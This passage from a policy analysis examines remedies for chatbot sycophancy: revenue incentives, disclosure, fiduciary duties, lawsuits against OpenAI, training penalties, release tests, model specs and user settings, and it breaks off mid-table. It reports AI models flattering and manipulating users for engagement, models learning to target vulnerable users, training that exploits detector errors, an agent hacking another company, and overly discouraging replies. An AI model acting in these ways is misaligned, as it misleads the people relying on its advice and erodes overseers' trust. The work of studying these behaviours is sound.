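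Telling users whose interest a chatbot serves may not settle whether they are being deceived. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, a forum post, uses fireflies to raise the question of whether a signal can still deceive those who have adjusted to it. If predators and mates send the same flash equally often, and the males have adjusted to this, the flash is no longer evidence and doesn't move their estimate in the wrong direction. Fallis and Lewis, in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, note that a mimic's victim learns something true, that he is facing either the real thing or a copy. They offer a new account of what signals mean to explain how the mimic still misleads him.

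In the earlier example, disclosure could remove nearly all of the chatbot's misleading effect. A user who learned that it praises 80% of weak plans would put the chance that hers was sound at 54%, not 90%. But she would need the rate to make this adjustment, and a notice that the company earns money from subscriptions, or that the chatbot can make mistakes, doesn't provide it.

Even with a precise notice, she would get a nearly worthless verdict instead of a false one. She came for advice, and she still would not have heard about the cost of delivery. Disclosure also protects people less against manipulation, which can work even on those who notice it. Many of the people who replied to Jessie said again that they were leaving.

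## Remedies aimed at the company: revenue, disclosure and law

If a chatbot flatters people because flattery makes money, one remedy is to change how the company makes it. Advertising is the usual target.

### Keeping advertising out

OpenAI says that it keeps ads separate from ChatGPT's answers, but this doesn't remove the company's reason to prolong conversations. A stricter separation would also hide advertising revenue from the staff who train the models and choose between versions. They couldn't then choose the version that sold the most ads, but they could still choose the one that brought people back most often, which might have nearly the same effect.

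In *Claude is a space to think* (2026), Anthropic promised to keep ads out of conversations with Claude. It argued that ads would give it a reason to optimise for time spent and return visits, even though the most useful conversation may be a short one. It left open the possibility of changing this policy, but said it would explain why if it did. A company could write such a promise into its customers' contracts, but most of these contracts let the company change the terms.

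Refusing ads keeps one incentive from growing, but it doesn't end flattery. HH was released before ChatGPT had ads, and in Klem and Peters's comparison, Claude flattered people more in its ad-free app than through developer access.

### A non-profit chatbot trained on ratings

A charity's chatbot would very probably flatter users if the charity trained it on their ratings, because Shapira and colleagues' formula doesn't include the owner's finances. The non-profit Allen Institute's models are highly sycophantic, though they may have inherited some of their sycophancy from commercial models. A charity may also want more users, since growth impresses donors.

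Ownership matters more after training, when the owner decides which version to release. A charity that finds its most popular version is also its most flattering can choose another without losing revenue. In the earlier invented example, no longer choosing versions by return rate cut flattery by 7 points, and removing ratings from training cut it by 15. A change of owner might achieve the first reduction, but the second would still require a change to the training.

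### Pay that does not depend on usage

Regulators have already tried to separate stock analysts' pay from a conflicting interest. In 2003, a settlement with ten large American investment banks stopped them from basing analysts' pay on investment-banking revenue. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues found in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (2009) that optimistic recommendations became rarer after the settlement and related rules, and that analysts whose bank had ties to a company were no longer more likely than other analysts to issue them. Those analysts were still reluctant to issue pessimistic recommendations, however, and recommendations became less informative overall.

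Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), a list of questions by three former federal officials, asks whether executives responsible for sycophancy earn more when user numbers, revenue per user or daily messages per user rise. OpenAI's "Code Orange" memo set a target for daily users, but that doesn't show that anyone's bonus depended on meeting it.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 why paying people for one measurable result can distort the rest of their work. Suppose a product manager can make a chatbot more useful or make it harder to put down, and both bring people back. Without a bonus, she puts 2 units of effort into usefulness because she cares about users. With a bonus for return visits, she adds 3 units to each, so she puts 5 into making the chatbot useful and 3 into making it harder to put down.

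Whether users gain from scrapping the bonus depends on how much harm the stickiness does. If a unit of stickiness does half as much harm as a unit of usefulness does good, users get a net benefit of 3.5 with the bonus and 2 without it. If it does one and a half times as much harm, they get 0.5 with the bonus and 2 without it. The case for detaching pay from usage is therefore stronger for a companion app that makes people feel guilty about leaving than for a chatbot that gushes slightly. Employees who own shares would still gain from growth even without the bonus.

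### Publishing targets and test criteria

The former officials also ask whether companies have A/B tested how sycophancy affects growth, retention or paid subscriptions, and whether they will publish their sycophancy benchmarks. A useful disclosure would state which metrics managers use to decide on a release, how the model scored for flattery and which staff objections managers overruled. In HH's case, this would have shown how heavily managers weighed return visits against the testers' doubts, which outsiders still don't know.

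The woman with the snack boxes could do little with such a document. Suppose she will leave her job only if she thinks the plan is at least 70% likely to be sound. Learning how often the chatbot praises weak plans would change her decision, since that information lowered a user's estimate from 90% to 54% in the earlier example. It would make no difference to someone willing to go ahead at even odds, or to someone who had already resigned.

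She couldn't learn that rate from a published target for daily visits, and even a document that included it would have to reach her before she decided. She would also need someone else to ask, and some of the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed had no one else.

Disclosure can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more for accurate estimates suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more for high estimates suggested about $20 when this incentive was kept secret and about $24 when it was disclosed. Estimators who knew about the incentive allowed for it, but not by enough, and their estimates were higher than those of people who didn't know. One explanation is that advisers felt freer to exaggerate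 after a warning. A model may not feel this, but its maker could still adjust it to offset users' scepticism.

Published targets are more useful to people who compare products professionally. A hospital could refuse to buy a chatbot whose maker selects versions by how much time users spend on them, and researchers could check whether the published scores were accurate. Regulators could compare a company's public promises with its internal targets. OpenAI has told users that its goals are aligned with theirs. If its records showed otherwise, that statement could become evidence in a deception case.

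### A duty of loyalty

A stronger remedy would require the company to put the user's interests first. Doctors and lawyers are fiduciaries, so the law requires them to act for the people who rely on them. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin argued that online companies that collect people's data and invite their trust should owe them similar, though narrower, duties. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog's *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021) proposed forbidding such companies to use data or design products in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust them. Both proposals grew out of privacy law, but they may also suit chatbots, because people confide in them and take their advice.

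A duty of loyalty could cover cases that deception law misses. Traditional fiduciary law can make a financial adviser hand over a secret commission even if his advice was good, because he had no right to profit from his position without the client's consent. Similarly, a company might breach its duty by choosing a clingier version of its chatbot to raise return visits, even if it misled no one.

A user's best interests are hard to determine. The American Bar Association's model rules partly solve this problem for lawyers by letting the client set the objectives but requiring the lawyer to give candid advice, even when the client won't like it. Under a similar rule, the chatbot could help the woman pursue a risky business, but it would have to mention the delivery costs. It could also offer sympathy to someone who asked only for that.

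Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that company directors already owe duties to shareholders. A business that earns money by keeping people online can't easily be loyal to both its shareholders and its users. Khan and Pozen also feared that a vague duty to users would make these companies look respectable and distract lawmakers from the companies' size and business models.

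Balkin replied in 2020 that directors may pursue profit only within the law, so a new legal duty to users would limit what they could do for shareholders. That seems legally right, since companies already obey safety rules that cost them money. The practical worry that the duty would leave the company's financial incentive in place is harder to answer. A doctor who earns a fee for each procedure has a duty of loyalty to patients but still has a reason to recommend procedures. A court would also have to work out which of a chatbot's many design choices had put the company's interests ahead of the user's.

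OpenAI's main business is a Delaware public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people it affects. This lets directors favour users at some cost to profit, but it doesn't require them to put users first, and users can't sue directors who don't.

### What US law counts as deceptive

US consumer law already prohibits some misleading behaviour, without a new duty. Since 1983, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, has treated a statement, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. States have similar laws. Florida's test, as set out in the state Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, is whether the practice is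 likely to mislead a reasonable consumer "to the consumer's detriment".

The state doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone, because the law aims to protect buyers from false impressions, which harm them just as much when the seller is sincere. But Florida may seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, meaning one where the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. In the earlier subscription example, a one-point rise in the renewal rate was worth $100 per customer. If flattery produced that rise, and a court counted each misled customer as a violation, a 1% chance of paying the full penalty would cancel the gain.

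Federal law also prohibits unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. This test doesn't require a false statement, so it suits hooks such as the companion Jessie's "one more thing" better than the deception test does.

Negligence and product-defect claims concern how the company built and tested the product, while deception claims concern the impression it gave. The main claims differ roughly as follows, though details vary by state:

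| Claim | What the plaintiff must show | Does the company's state of mind matter? | What winning might change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive practice | A reasonable consumer was likely to be misled about something important | Not for liability | Marketing and warnings |
| Unfair practice | Substantial, unavoidable injury that the benefits don't outweigh | Not for liability | The practice itself |
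| Negligence | Lack of reasonable care caused harm | It matters what the company should have foreseen | Testing, warnings and design |
| Design defect | The product was unsafe, often because a safer design was practicable | Not under strict liability | Design |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | The company knowingly made a false statement to get someone to rely on it | Yes | Compensation |
| Unjust enrichment | The company kept a gain that it would be unjust to keep | Usually not | The company gives up the gain |

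The woman with the snack boxes would find it hard to sue for negligence or a product defect, because she lost money but was not physically hurt. American courts usually bar defect claims, and many negligence claims, for purely financial losses. A family whose son died after talking to a chatbot can bring these claims much more easily. Her deception claim could also fail, because courts treat vague praise of a product as harmless sales talk, and "distinctive" could count as that. "Well thought through" is more specific, but it describes her plan, and most deception cases concern what a company says about its own product.

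Families may still have to show that a chatbot is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let defect claims against Character.AI proceed if they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. Flattery is hard to classify as either design or conversation, because a company can design a chatbot's general tendency to praise people, but each compliment is also part of a conversation.

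If a case reaches the question of design, OpenAI's newer models could help the plaintiffs. A 1974 California decision, *Ault v. International Harvester*, allows plaintiffs in strict-liability cases to use a manufacturer's later changes as evidence. They could argue that GPT-5, which flatters users less than GPT-4o, shows that a safer design was feasible. OpenAI could answer that it didn't yet know how to build GPT-5 when it released GPT-4o.

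### The cases against OpenAI

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to agree with people and act like a friend because longer conversations yield more training data, more paid subscriptions and a higher market value.

The complaint's main example is Allan Brooks, a Canadian who came to believe he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. A former OpenAI safety researcher who examined his chat logs found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of their communications and flattered him in 91%. According to the complaint, ChatGPT told Brooks he needed a paid subscription to develop his theory further, and he bought one immediately.

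There is more than one possible explanation for a delusion that leads to a sale, even though it looks bad. A model that had learned in training to encourage people would encourage Brooks whether or not he paid, and it might mention the paid version simply because that version could do more. The state also makes all its claims, except those about public statements, "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for what it believes but hasn't yet proved.

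The complaint addresses engagement mostly in its unfairness count, which covers features that promote compulsive, prolonged use and false displays of human emotion that win users' trust and further engagement. The deception count covers claims that ChatGPT is safe, capable and properly tested, its human manner, and OpenAI's failure to warn of its dangers. It doesn't accuse OpenAI of concealing a commercial interest in flattery. If Florida won only on deception, OpenAI might be able to comply by changing its advertising and warnings while ChatGPT went on praising weak business plans. The ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists the other counts, which include negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and fraudulent misrepresentation.

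On June 12, 2026, a coalition of state attorneys general ordered OpenAI to hand over documents on subjects including advertising, user engagement and retention, and model sycophancy. *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026) puts the number of states at 42 and attributes the report to the Wall Street Journal, but the Journal passage quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) mentions only "a coalition". Forty-two attorneys general had signed an earlier letter about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.

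A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't establish wrongdoing. But this one may do more than any of the lawsuits to explain the flattery, because internal documents could show how much weight OpenAI gave return visits when it chose HH. OpenAI said it took the states' concerns seriously and would engage constructively.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the suits are separate but share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to raise engagement and build dependence.

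Arizona comes closest to alleging a concealed interest. It accuses OpenAI of hiding features that made ChatGPT unusually sycophantic to maximise the time people spent on it (Filips, *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*, 2026). Idaho links users' trust and dependence to subscriptions and advertising revenue (Common Dreams, *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*, 2026).

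The eight states want penalties, damages and court orders that change how ChatGPT works, especially for young people. They also want the profits they say OpenAI made from young users who were harmed, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Taking away those profits would directly reduce what the company gains from harmful engagement, but a court would first have to work out which profits came from that engagement.

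Oregon sued OpenAI on November 17 for at least $2 billion. Two of its five claims are under the state's trade-practices law, and the others are for negligence, unjust enrichment and public nuisance. According to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI "deliberately engineered" ChatGPT with features meant to hook users, including sycophantic replies. Proving this would strengthen a claim for extra penalties, but OpenAI would have a plausible defence to that charge if it argued that the model acquired these tendencies through training rather than by design.

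Other suits have less to do with flattery. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* describes a consumer-protection suit alleging that ChatGPT gives harmful advice and is addictive to children. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports on California's suit of November 16 over an OpenAI agent that hacked into another AI company. California claims that OpenAI's promises about safety and security are deceptive.

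Many private suits are also under way. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed a dozen before October 2026 and added four on the day the eight states sued. California courts are handling many of these cases together as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. Earlier suits in the state alleged negligence, product liability, wrongful death and assisted suicide. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss claims over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that established law doesn't recognise them.

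In September 2025, the FTC opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they make money from user engagement and how they test for harm to children. The agency used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

The states' claims remain allegations. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* notes that all the allegations may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections. The states reply that the new version isn't clearly safer.

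### Laws on manipulation and companion chatbots

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads someone to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. OpenAI's revenue is running at about $50 billion a year, 7% of which is about $3.5 billion.

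The ban applies if a system's objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour. It covers "purposefully" manipulative techniques, but according to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a system can learn such techniques without its provider intending it, for example when it is trained on human feedback that manipulation can exploit. The Act could therefore apply even if the trained-disposition explanation is correct and nobody intended the habit. The woman with the snack boxes lost her savings, which might count as significant harm, but she would have to show that ordinary flattery had impaired her judgment enough for the ban to apply. Keeping someone in a conversation for another minute and a half, as Jessie did, would rarely cause enough harm.

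California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to chatbots that can meet people's social needs and sustain a relationship. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it human, and have a procedure for suicidal users. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

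An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. Legislators removed that provision before passing the law. New York's law on AI companions also requires regular reminders that the user isn't talking to a human and a procedure for suicidal users, but it doesn't restrict engagement techniques.

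Washington's House Bill 2225, introduced in 2026, goes further to protect minors. It targets "manipulative engagement techniques" that prolong an emotional relationship with a chatbot, such as excessive praise meant to create attachment and displays of distress when a child tries to leave. The bill addresses what De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps more directly than a reminder every three hours does. But such a ban wouldn't have changed the reply about the snack boxes, because the user was an adult asking for business advice.

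## Remedies aimed at training and at the user's choices

If a chatbot praises weak business plans because training rewarded agreement, the developer can change the reward. Shapira and colleagues worked out when training on ratings makes agreement more common and derived the smallest correction that would prevent the increase.

### A penalty on agreement

The developer subtracts an amount λ (lambda) from the reward for every answer that agrees with a user's false belief. As before, β is how hard training pushes, A is the average of exp(β × reward) over the agreeing answers, and C is the same average over the correcting ones. The penalty is:

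λ = ln(A ÷ C) ÷ β, or zero if A is no larger than C

Subtracting λ multiplies the weight of each agreeing answer by C ÷ A. Both kinds of answer then have the same average weight, so training does not change the share of answers that agree.

In the earlier example, a woman believed that one in five visitors would subscribe to the snack boxes, and agreeing with her always earned 0.5 more reward than correcting her. The penalty is therefore 0.5 for any β. At β = 4, training without the penalty raised agreement from 40% to 83%, while training with it would leave agreement at 40%.

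The correction is the smallest possible in the sense that, among all the models that agree no more often than before, the penalised one is closest to the model that ordinary training would have produced. Shapira and colleagues define closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Because every agreeing answer loses the same amount, training still favours a clear correction of the user over a muddled one.

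But the penalty only stops agreement from rising during this stage of training, and agreement may already be high when the stage begins. Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in three open models came from imitating example answers. If the penalty worked equally well on their broader measure, OLMo 3 would have stayed at about 84% instead of rising to 88%.

Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not work on new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all of them. This penalty controls only the average rate of agreement. Suppose that agreement earns 0.8 extra reward on business plans and 0.2 on factual questions, and that the model starts by agreeing with 40% of the false beliefs in each. At β = 4, a single penalty of about 0.54 keeps the average at 40%, but the model would agree with 65% of the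 false beliefs in business plans and 15% of those in factual questions.

To apply either version, the developer has to know which prompts contain a false belief, because penalising agreement elsewhere would teach the model to contradict users who are right. The developer also needs a detector that can tell whether an answer endorses the belief. This could be another language model, a small model trained for the purpose, or a reading of a model's internal activations. Shapira and colleagues expect any detector to make mistakes, which training could exploit. The reply about the snack boxes didn't question the claim that one in five visitors would subscribe, but it didn't state the claim either, so a detector might classify the reply as neutral. Even a perfect detector of agreement could miss the praise, which Vennemeyer and colleagues traced to a separate direction inside the model.

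Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, and their experiments with public reward models support their account of the problem more than their remedy. They credit Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman's *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) with showing that a similar penalty reduces sycophancy when a system picks the best of several drafts. It is still unknown whether the smallest correction preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

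A developer could also change how it collects judgments. If the bias is worst when people rate answers to their own prompts, as Shapira and colleagues conjecture, then a stranger should rate them instead. In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Quan Cheng (2026) proposes asking raters what is wrong with an answer instead of which of two answers is better. Raters who compare answers weigh accuracy, tone and detail all at once, and can easily mistake agreement for quality. Listing faults lets them point to errors that others can check. Cheng offers no new experiments and concedes that tone and helpfulness are hard to define this way. Raters could confirm a fault such as a missing delivery cost, but a rater who shares the user's misconception won't list it.

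### Tests that can block a release

OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could have stopped the release of HH, and has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems. How much protection this gives depends on how the test is designed.

An average across users can hide a model's worst behaviour. Suppose a company runs 1,000 test prompts and its current model gives a harmful endorsement on 10% of them. A new model behaves the same way with most users but endorses every bad idea from a vulnerable 2%, as Williams and colleagues' models learned to do. Its overall rate is 11.8%, and a difference that small could easily be chance. If 200 of the prompts came from people who seemed vulnerable, a rise from 10% to 100% within that group would be unmistakable.

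The limit also has to be fixed in advance, not set relative to the last release. A company that lets each new model be one point more sycophantic than the last can add ten points in ten releases. The previous version can also be a poor standard. When OpenAI withdrew HH, it returned to GG, which Sam Altman had already called too sycophantic.

A company that tests only for flattery may release a chatbot that is needlessly harsh. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, its name for replies that are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Measuring both reveals the trade-off, but someone still has to decide how much discouragement to accept in exchange for less flattery. That depends on what users are doing. An unwelcome reply is easier to justify when someone is about to spend her savings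 than when she is sharing a first poem.

A test can't block a release if managers can waive it, as when OpenAI set aside its testers' doubts about HH. A company will find it harder to justify overriding the result if it sets its limit before seeing the user numbers.

### Written rules for behaviour

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave and train the models on that text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids the company's models to pursue "revenue or upsell for OpenAI", and neither developers nor users can override the rule. In its example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and the assistant should reply that the free plan may be enough. Florida alleges that ChatGPT told Allan Brooks he needed a subscription to develop his imaginary discovery. The rule forbids that kind of answer.

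But the rule concerns a goal that the model probably doesn't have. A model that flatters out of habit can make money for OpenAI without pursuing revenue, so it could obey this rule and still praise the snack boxes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a broader commitment to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This commitment covers OpenAI's own intentions in training, but it leaves OpenAI to judge which time is beneficial and doesn't clearly rule out choosing between finished versions of a model by how often people return.

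OpenAI handles flattery through defaults that users can change. An excited message is enough to shift the tone of a reply, but only an explicit instruction can override the defaults on truthfulness and objectivity. By this standard, the woman's enthusiasm at midnight justified a warm reply, but not telling her that the plan was well thought through.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude relies more on explained values and judgment than on fixed rules. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude only as they would to "a trusted friend who cares about our wellbeing", because it does them good and not out of compulsion. It asks Claude to consider "the long-term flourishing of the user" as well as immediate interests. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, since someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. Claude should also look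 for the purpose behind a request, such as by pointing out other bugs when it fixes one. For the snack boxes, that would mean drafting the pitch and mentioning the delivery cost.

Anthropic avoids narrow rules partly because a model may generalise from them more broadly than the developer intended. A model that must always recommend professional help, even when it doesn't suit the person, might learn to prioritise protecting itself over helping. A rule to criticise every business plan could also generalise in unintended ways.

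### Whether models follow the rules

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 parts of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply from 1 to 7, and a median grade of 6 or 7 counted as compliance. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

The improvement over GPT-4o is probably real, since independent tests also found less flattery in OpenAI's later models. But the grading model scored its own answers highest, and the older models had been trained on earlier versions of the rules. Two or three conversations for each part of the Spec are also too few to show whether models follow any particular rule, such as the one on revenue. And the conversations were simple and everyday, whereas Brooks's delusion grew over a very long exchange.

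Anthropic reported, again from its own assessment, that Claude Opus 5 scored particularly high on adherence to the constitution. When it published the constitution, Anthropic warned that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere" to it. Klem and Peters, who are independent of the company, measured social sycophancy of 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in its consumer app, although their benchmark counts some emotional validation that Anthropic might consider kind. Written rules give outsiders a useful standard for judging a model, but they don't prevent flattery by themselves. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released HH.

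### Ratings collected later

A developer could remove all unwanted bias from its training and still serve the woman badly if it learned only from what she liked at midnight. To take her later judgment into account, the developer has to ask her again.

Such follow-ups are practical. *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (2025), by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice. Two to three weeks after the conversation, their wellbeing was no better than a control group's, which same-day ratings couldn't have shown.

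Waiting weeks for every rating would slow training down. In *RLHS* (2025), Kaiqu Liang and colleagues avoided this delay when training chatbots to advise consumers. Before rating a reply, the evaluator saw a simulation of its likely consequences, such as a customer buying a product and discovering that it lacked a feature. Models trained on these ratings served customers substantially better than models trained on immediate ratings. The method depends on accurate simulation, and the consequences of buying a television are easier to simulate than those of starting a business.

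Later ratings can also mislead if unhappy users have left. Suppose 100 people receive flattering advice, and a month later 60 regret following it and 40 are glad. If a tenth of the regretful users and half of the glad ones answer a survey, the company gets 6 complaints and 20 favourable replies. The company would conclude that 77% were satisfied, when only 40% were. It therefore has to contact people who stopped using the product, and they have little reason to reply.

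Asking about regret creates another bias. Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec argued in *The Experience of Regret* (1995) that people regret actions more in the short term and inaction more in the long term. A chatbot trained on the regret users report after one month might learn to talk people out of starting businesses, because someone who never starts one has no failed business to regret. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant similarly learned to discourage travel. A better question is whether the advice left out anything the user needed to know, because the answer depends less on how the venture turned out.

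### A mode trained for wellbeing

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode that they train and evaluate for users' long-term wellbeing. The proposal covers personal guidance, such as advice on relationships, habits and hard decisions. Companies would keep ordinary training for tasks like coding and summarising.

Their example is someone who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer each time, but hearing it for weeks can lead the person to put off looking honestly at the relationship. Rating each reply separately would not penalize that effect.

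The paper describes several ways to reward better conversations. The one that takes the fewest resources is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as inviting the user to consider another person's view or offering sympathy without endorsing a claim. Researchers would first have to check that these features predict good outcomes. A developer could also train a model to predict how an unfinished conversation will turn out. The approach that takes the most resources is to compare whole conversations by their results and favour those that leave people with less regret or more clarity. Anderson and colleagues suggest using follow-ups days or weeks later for evaluation first, and for training only once researchers have validated them.

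A company might prefer to keep its existing model and add a "frank" button. Anderson and colleagues argue that the button would work against a model trained for approval. The *FIGS* results partly support them, because models told to prioritise accuracy also withheld praise that users deserved. Training might teach a model to tell deserved praise from flattery, but Anderson and colleagues only propose a mode trained this way and do not test one.

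The larger weakness is that people have to turn the mode on themselves, and those most likely to do so already suspect that they need to hear criticism. The woman with the snack boxes thought she was getting a business opinion, so she had no reason to look for a wellbeing setting.

### Settings and break reminders

A user can also protect herself from her later wishes. In the afternoon, she could tell the chatbot to list any costs a plan leaves out before praising it. This would fit the two-selves model, in which a forward-looking self bears the consequences of what an impulsive self does later.

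Good evidence supports such limits on phones. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song randomly gave some of about 2,000 American adults a tool for setting daily time limits on their apps. Over 12 weeks, access to the tool reduced use of social media, browsers and YouTube by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, though nobody paid the participants to set limits. Many people evidently wanted to use these apps less than they otherwise would have. Flattery is harder to limit than time, however, because users notice when an app closes but may not notice when a reply leaves out a drawback.

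A limit also has to hold when the user no longer wants it. Under the Model Spec, a later instruction replaces an earlier one of equal authority. If the setting the woman chose in the afternoon counts as an ordinary instruction, she can cancel it at midnight by typing "just be nice". A company could offer a stronger setting that takes a day to switch off. The delay would hold her to her own decision without the company deciding what is good for her.

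Break reminders, like those in long ChatGPT sessions, require less of the user and probably achieve less. Some evidence comes from online gambling. In *Testing Normative and Self-Appraisal Feedback in an Online Slot-Machine Pop-Up in a Real-World Setting* (2015), Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths used 1.6 million sessions to compare two versions of a message that appeared after 1,000 consecutive slot-machine games. Of the players who saw a simple message, 0.67% stopped, compared with 1.39% of those whose message also told them how unusual such long play was and addressed common false beliefs about gambling. Chatbot users may be easier to interrupt than people who have just played 1,000 games, but a reminder that most people dismiss won't change much. Reminders also address only the length of a conversation, and the woman got her bad advice in one reply.

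### The objection from paternalism

A company that tries to serve users' long-term interests is open to the complaint that it treats adults like children. People disagree about what a good life is, and a chatbot trained for wellbeing would promote one company's answer to millions of users. It might also lecture them. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI says the assistant should write the plan, and counts it as a violation if the reply dwells on the need to justify the business ethically.

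Telling the woman about delivery costs, by contrast, gives her a fact that is relevant to her goal and leaves the decision to her. OpenAI's Model Spec compares the assistant to a conscientious employee who may push back politely but respects the final decision. Amanda Askell of Anthropic made a similar point in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026): "We like people looking out for us without being paternalistic." A chatbot becomes paternalistic when it refuses to draft the pitch until she fixes the plan, or hides an option because she might choose it.

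Warmth is a harder case, because users may know all the facts and still want it. Anderson and colleagues propose that users choose the chatbot's role themselves. It could be a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. The chatbot would briefly explain any pushback in terms of the user's stated goals. Its limits would be hard to call paternalistic, because the user would set them and could overrule the chatbot or change its role.

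This reply works well for people who make a choice, but most people keep the defaults, which the company picks. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that defaults, labels and the framing of a menu can still steer users. A company that calls one mode "supportive" and another "critical" has already influenced which one users choose. No default is neutral either, since a chatbot that flatters everyone until they object also reflects somebody's idea of what people should have.

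The objection is weaker for children, because few people would give a thirteen-year-old's wish for constant praise as much weight as an adult's. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out separate principles for users aged 13 to 17 on the grounds that their developmental needs differ from adults'.

### Who measures what users want on reflection

A company that surveys its own users decides what to ask, when to ask it and whom to count. It could ask the next morning, before the delivery bills arrive, or exclude people who have cancelled. Even a company acting in good faith has an incentive to choose, from several reasonable measures, the one that makes its popular product look beneficial.

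In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. A competitor has less reason than the developer to overlook a fault, but it can only test how a model behaves and can't find out whether the other company's users were glad of the advice a month later.

GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* distinguishes evidence about how models behave from evidence about the processes developers follow, and finds "significant gaps" in what is available. Outsiders can collect much of the evidence about behavior by sending a chatbot weak business plans and seeing how it responds, but they need the company's records to learn whether managers chose a version because users returned to it more often.

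Measuring reflective preference also requires access to users. An independent body could survey a random sample of current and former users, with questions fixed in advance, and publish the answers. The company would supply the sample but wouldn't learn who replied. Participation would have to be voluntary and the questions few, because people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-ups raise privacy risks, but point out that companies already optimise for engagement without anyone auditing the effects on people's lives.

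Even in an independent survey, users may report wishes that the product has shaped. Someone who has talked to a warm chatbot every night for a year may sincerely endorse the habit after long reflection. To find out how much the product influenced that judgment, researchers would need a comparison group that had used a different version.

### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

A remedy can succeed on its own terms and leave the cause of the flattery in place:

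| Main cause | Change the company's targets | Correct training and test before release | Train on later ratings | Offer settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
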